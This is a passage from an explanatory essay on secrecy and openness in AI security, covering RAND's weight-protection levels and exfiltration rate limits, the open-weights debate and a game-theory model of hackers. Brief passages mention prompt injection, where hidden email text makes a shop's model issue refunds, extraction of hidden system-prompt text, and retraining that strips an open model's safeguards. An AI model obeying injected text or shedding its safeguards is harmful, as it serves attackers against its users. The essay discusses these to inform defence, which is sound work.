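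RAND suggests such a limit. In one of its examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, extracting the 375 gigabytes would take about 107 years. Knowing the exact limit would not help thieves, which is what Kerckhoffs asked of a good system.

RAND also suggests letting each researcher remove one gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. Together these accounts could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. RAND advises owners to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the full size or less, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. The 50 accounts could remove a tenth in two months. A limit on the total is safer than a limit on each person, and RAND's stricter levels require a limit on the total. Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits extremely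 useful, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

Small secrets can be very hard to keep if many people need them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, study the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. Some of these insights fit into a few sentences. For example, the researchers say an overheard phone call could have given away the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

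| Secret | Size | Who needs to know it | What the owner can do after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Tens of bytes | Very few people, or only a device | Replace it |
| Algorithmic insight | From a sentence to a large body of code | Many researchers and engineers | Find a new insight |
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes or more | Few people need direct access | Train a new model, while the thief keeps the old one |

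A key is small enough to fit inside protected hardware, but its size also makes it quick to steal. Model weights are much larger and take longer to copy, which gives their owner a chance to stop a theft while it is happening.

### Three plans for protecting AI secrets

RAND's 2024 report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and sets out five security levels, each intended to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

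| Level | Attackers | Scale of a single operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storing weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult |
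| 4 | Most state operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth level. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a nonprofit task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their standard is a first draft and covers measures that take years to prepare. Under it, laboratories would keep weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, so thieves could not get the weights out even if nobody noticed them trying. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. The design may also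 make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's approach to algorithmic insights. They list 44 kinds of attack, including six that are specific to insights, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single person or computer holds all of it. At the second security level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. By the fourth, encryption separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site. The researchers acknowledge that compartmentalisation suits AI research badly, because the work often requires combining ideas from several areas.

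### Do the plans depend on secrecy?

The three plans are public, and their main barriers do not depend on keeping their design secret. From the third level up, RAND wants outside testers to receive the system's design and code. It also wants independent layers of security, two at the third level and eight at the fifth, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If testers break one layer, RAND considers the whole system to have failed.

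RAND's fourth level calls for treating details of the weight security system as sensitive and hiding some monitoring systems from most employees. This secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the other barriers would still work after these details were disclosed. Thiergart and colleagues quote US government guidance that recommends obfuscation to slow reverse engineering, but their limit on outgoing data does not depend on obfuscation.

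A few measures work only if the attacker does not know certain facts. RAND recommends honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it, though many of its experts thought them ineffective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest canary traps, which plant false information to expose leaks. For example, a company can give each employee a slightly different document and identify the source of a leak from the version that gets out. The company can disclose that it uses these methods as long as it hides where the decoys are or which details are false. Those facts resemble a key because they are small and easy to change.

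RAND's second level includes a more doubtful example, private text that the developer adds before each user's prompt to make the model harder to manipulate. The text is easy to replace, but users may get the model to reveal it. RAND warns that AI-specific defences like this are less reliable than most of its other measures.

### Doubts about guarding weights at all

Some practitioners think that weights will leak however well their protection is designed. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett calls RAND's recommendations good security policy but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. He compares weights to Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films, which owners or governments failed to control.

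Unix is his main example. The telecommunications company AT&T owned it and let universities see the source code under strict legal conditions, which many people ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code for about twenty years. By around 1995, the open-source system Linux had become a credible replacement, and the secret Unix code lost most of its value.

Brundage's essay contains a reply to the first part of this argument, though it does not mention Muffett. Universities needed to read the Unix source code for their research, so AT&T had to give them copies. Users of a hosted model can get answers without receiving the weights, and even most researchers at AI companies can work without direct access to them. Music and films are also poor comparisons, because the seller has to deliver the content to the customer. Cryptography is closer to an algorithmic insight than to weights, since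 people can carry the idea in their heads. Brundage agrees that protecting most insights would probably cost too much, and proposes concentrating on the weights of the few most capable models.

His reply does not show that such protection will succeed. Some of RAND's experts believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought even the third level would be enough. Companies may also refuse the cost and delay of strict isolation. Brundage himself warns that a firm whose research slows by half will lose to its competitors, so he wants governments to help pay for better security tools.

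Linux's developers did not need to steal Unix, because they wrote a replacement. Likewise, perfect security for one company's weights would not stop another company from training an equally capable model and releasing it. RAND accepts that there is no point in securing copies of a model that is already public. Guarding weights can therefore preserve a lead only until others catch up, and its value depends on how long that takes and what the owner does with the time.

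## Whether publishing models makes them more secure

Some people in the AI industry think that publishing weights makes AI safer than guarding them does. Their case became prominent in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify). It performed almost as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against such models. More than 200 companies and other organisations responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft put on its website.

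Most of the letter concerns competition and cost, but the signatories also make an argument about security. They write that open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that the same may be true of AI. Kerckhoffs's second rule does not settle the matter, since a system that could survive publication need not be published. The argument has to stand on its own premises, and it needs four:

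1. Outsiders who examine a system find flaws that its makers missed.
2. Outsiders can examine weights as usefully as they can examine code.
3. When somebody finds a flaw, it gets fixed in the copies that people use.
4. Defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. The signatories had been a little more cautious, writing that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models.

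Both sides have money at stake. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Meta and Mistral have released their own models. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed late. Anthropic also sells access to closed models and did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this was never his aim.

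### Finding flaws in weights

Cryptography offers good evidence that outsiders find flaws in published designs. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic's researchers described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no production system. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), Liu, Jia and colleagues, a group led from Tsinghua University, used AI agents to attack weakened versions of two standard algorithms. They solved a public challenge that had been unsolved for fifteen years, and the model costs for all thirteen results totaled less than $1,000.

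But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will study it. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) drew lessons for AI researchers from computer security's long experience of openness. They strongly favour transparency, but they repeat Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people read the code and developers fix bugs promptly. They also cite a worry that the people who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to maintain it.

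Weights are also harder to examine than code. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading software, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of learned numbers. As Hall and colleagues note, people often have to judge deep-learning systems by their inputs and outputs alone. White-box access still helps a great deal. For example, testers can retrain the model to see which dangerous abilities its safeguards were hiding. A developer could give testers this access without publishing the weights, but would then choose who the testers are.

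Hall and colleagues find the comparison with security weaker for training data. Ordinary software usually keeps its design clearly separate from the private data it handles, whereas a model's training data shapes everything it does. Suppose a bank's model rejects too many loan applications from one town. An outsider with the weights can measure the bias, but may need the training data to explain it. Publishing that data could expose the people in it and create legal trouble for the developer. Publishing only the weights also carries some risk, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from them.

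They see another difference in metrics, the measurable goals that developers use in place of what they really want. People can game a metric once they know it, and Hall and colleagues find no good analogue for this in security. For example, if a safety test's questions are public, a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those questions. Testers can get around this by publishing their method and keeping the questions secret, rather like a key, as long as they can write new ones after a leak. This approach is much less practical for a metric used in training, because changing the metric means training the model again.

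### Fixing flaws after release

The signatories say that open models allow many teams to find and fix vulnerabilities, but concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei also says that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

Whether users fix a flaw in an open-weight model depends on whom the flaw hurts. Suppose a shop uses such a model to answer customers' emails, and researchers discover that hidden text in an email can make it give refunds. The shop will want a fix, and as with open-source software, it doesn't have to wait for the original developer. It can download a corrected version or pay someone to retrain its copy. Now suppose researchers discover that an hour of retraining makes the model help with cyberattacks. A criminal who wants that help will keep the old copy, whatever the developer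 releases next.

The developer of a hosted model can change it for all users at once, including those who do not want the change. But outsiders depend on the developer to make the change. The signatories point out that closed models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

Flaws are also harder to report when weights are difficult to recall. Security researchers once argued over full disclosure, which means telling the public everything immediately. Most now prefer some form of graded disclosure, in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw and publishes after a delay. Hall and colleagues recommend a clear process of this kind for AI, but warn against copying the software process without changes. The people with a stake in an AI flaw are harder to identify, and their interests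 may conflict. If a model can be made to recite someone's medical record, that patient may want the flaw kept quiet while other patients want a warning. With open weights, the finder may also have to alert everyone who has modified or hosted the model, and a delay achieves little if many copies will never be fixed.

Hall and colleagues' case study, anonymised data, has a lesson for both sides. In the 2000s, researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets that AOL and Netflix had published. Open discussion of these attacks made organisations take the risk seriously and encouraged better methods, such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. The discussion also seems to have made organisations less willing to publish such datasets.

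### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. AI probably helps both sides in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in another open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the same letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies credited AI with giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Neither statement shows which side gains more.

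Defenders can also use capable models through a hosted service, without the weights. Liu and colleagues answer that closed services often refuse legitimate research on breaking ciphers, and that other scientists cannot properly reproduce work that relies on those services. They cite Kerckhoffs in calling for AI codebreaking tools to be open public infrastructure. This stretches the principle, which is not about who should have the tools to attack a cipher. Their results came from both open-weight and proprietary models, so the results do not show that open weights are essential.

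Liu and colleagues add that a new cipher takes five to ten years to design and standardise, while automated attacks spread as fast as computers can run them. They conclude that defenders need equal access, but someone more worried about attackers could use the same difference in speed to argue for restricting the models.

Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case. This scenario is a worry rather than a finding, but it shows why a good record in software cannot settle the question for biology, since a company can patch its servers overnight but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

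He proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The results would show how risky open models are. He accepts that such testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would have to include China. The signatories also want rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are fairly close if a dangerous result in a laboratory counts as a demonstration. But if somebody has to be hurt first, the evidence will arrive too late, because an openly released model can't be recalled.

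Testing open and closed models to the same standard requires different tests. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers should remove them too. They also need to be more thorough with open models because nobody can correct their mistakes after the release.

### A game between good and bad hackers

The signatories appeal to the experience of open-source software. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) tried to give that experience a theoretical basis. They used game theory to ask who is likely to find a flaw first, a good hacker who reports it or a bad hacker who exploits it. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper with Hall and Mundahl.

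Each hacker in their main models chooses one system to examine. Open systems cost nothing to examine, and closed systems cost something. When n hackers examine the same system, hacker i finds the flaw first with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{w(s_1)+w(s_2)+\dots+w(s_n)}$$

Here s is a hacker's skill, and w converts it into a weight that increases with skill. If two hackers have weights of 3 and 1, the stronger wins with probability 3/4 and the weaker with probability 1/4. If a third hacker with a weight of 2 joins, the first two hackers' chances fall to 3/6 and 1/6, which makes crowded systems less attractive to hackers.

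Suppose the weaker of the first two hackers must choose between an open system and a closed one, and expects the stronger hacker to choose the open one five times out of six. The weaker hacker always wins if they choose different systems, and wins a quarter of the time if they choose the same one. The weaker hacker's chance of winning is then 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/4) = 37.5% on the open system and 5/6 + (1/6 × 1/4) = 87.5% on the closed one. Suppose also that examining the closed system costs 3, and that a flaw is worth 4 to a good hacker and 10 to a bad one.

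| Weaker hacker | Expected gain from the open system | Expected gain from the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.375 × 4 = 1.5 | 0.875 × 4 − 3 = 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.375 × 10 = 3.75 | 0.875 × 10 − 3 = 5.75 |

Given the same skill and the same chances, a good hacker chooses the open system and a bad hacker chooses the closed one. The closed system is less crowded, but only someone who expects a large reward will go to the trouble of getting in, and that person is more often a criminal. Suppose that, of 20 bad hackers and 80 good ones, 10 of the bad and 8 of the good choose the closed system. Bad hackers then make up 56% of those examining the closed system and 12% of those examining the open one.

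Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to find a flaw first in a closed system than in an open one, and a good hacker is less likely to. They also estimate how many hackers are enough, assuming that a fifth are bad. An average of fewer than 500 was enough in 53 of the 54 settings they tried. The other setting, which needed up to 4,303, combined a costly closed system, wide differences in skill, and good hackers who were rewarded almost as well as bad ones.

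The result depends on several assumptions. Good and bad hackers must be equally skilled, and bad hackers must tend to gain more from a flaw than good ones do, which fits what Park and Park report about the market for vulnerabilities. The closed system must also be worth attacking. In the two-hacker version, the proof requires the bad hacker's reward to be at least twice the cost of examining the closed system, because otherwise both hackers might ignore it. Obscurity can therefore protect a system in the model if the cost of examining it is high enough. The model also assumes that the flaws good hackers find get fixed, and it leaves out everything that happens after discovery.

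### Do the assumptions fit downloaded weights?

The assumption about fixes is the least realistic one for downloaded weights. If a good hacker finds a way to remove a model's safeguards, the flaw remains in every existing copy, and criminals may learn about it from the published report. Finding the flaw first therefore matters much less, because the discovery does not stop anyone else from exploiting it.

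A person who wants help with a cyberattack only needs to run a copy of the model that will assist, and does not have to break into it. Thousands of people can do this at once, whether or not a well-meaning researcher noticed the ability first. The idea of a race to find flaws therefore applies better to flaws that hurt the people running an AI system than to abilities that help those people hurt others.

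The cost of examining an open system may not be zero either. Anyone can download a large model, but running and testing it takes expensive hardware. Park and Park's proof requires the cost to be zero only for some good hackers, however few. They acknowledge that the proof does not automatically apply if everyone has to pay, though they expect the result to hold when costs are small.

They acknowledge that AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them, leaving a growing backlog. They think this could strengthen the result, because good hackers will get less satisfaction from reporting flaws that nobody fixes, while AI may make flaws more profitable to exploit. Both changes would make good hackers less willing, relative to bad ones, to put effort into examining closed systems. But the backlog also makes a good hacker's discovery less valuable to the public, and their model does not include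 that loss.

Besides publication, Park and Park count good documentation, payments for reported flaws and promises not to sue honest researchers as openness. An AI company can offer all three while keeping its weights secret. It could also make flaws easier to find for good hackers alone by giving vetted researchers special access, which ought to raise the proportion of good hackers. But Hall and colleagues found that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws. Park and Park's model supports a strong criticism of those companies, since such terms are more likely to deter honest researchers than criminals, but it gives much less support to releasing weights.

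### Publishing a warning but withholding the method

Developers can also publish part of what they know. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, and they urged everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of their discoveries.

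The internet's standard algorithms are public, so any secrecy in this case concerned the attack on them rather than their design. Years of public scrutiny had not exposed the weaknesses, so an open design can still be flawed. However, openness did allow the two companies to examine the algorithms without anyone's permission.

For now, users of the affected algorithms partly depend on nobody else finding the same attacks. Kerckhoffs would not have accepted this permanently, but the companies are using secrecy only to gain time for a replacement. That time may be short, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration, which had been several years away, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

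Their caution fits the usual practice of graded disclosure. In July, Anthropic gave detailed descriptions of its attacks, which threatened no system in use. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, defends caution about disclosure in such cases but opposes slowing the research itself, since adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

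A partial warning has drawbacks. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA had issued its own advisory on December 2, also without specifying the affected systems. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian complained that officials would not say which encryption was weak while the experts who could explain it stayed quiet. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. People outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed also cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

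The statement also bears on open weights. Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They can do this because they still control the models. If they had published the weights of a model able to find these weaknesses, independent cryptographers could have used it to check the findings and look for more, but so could anyone hoping to exploit the weaknesses before the migration was complete.
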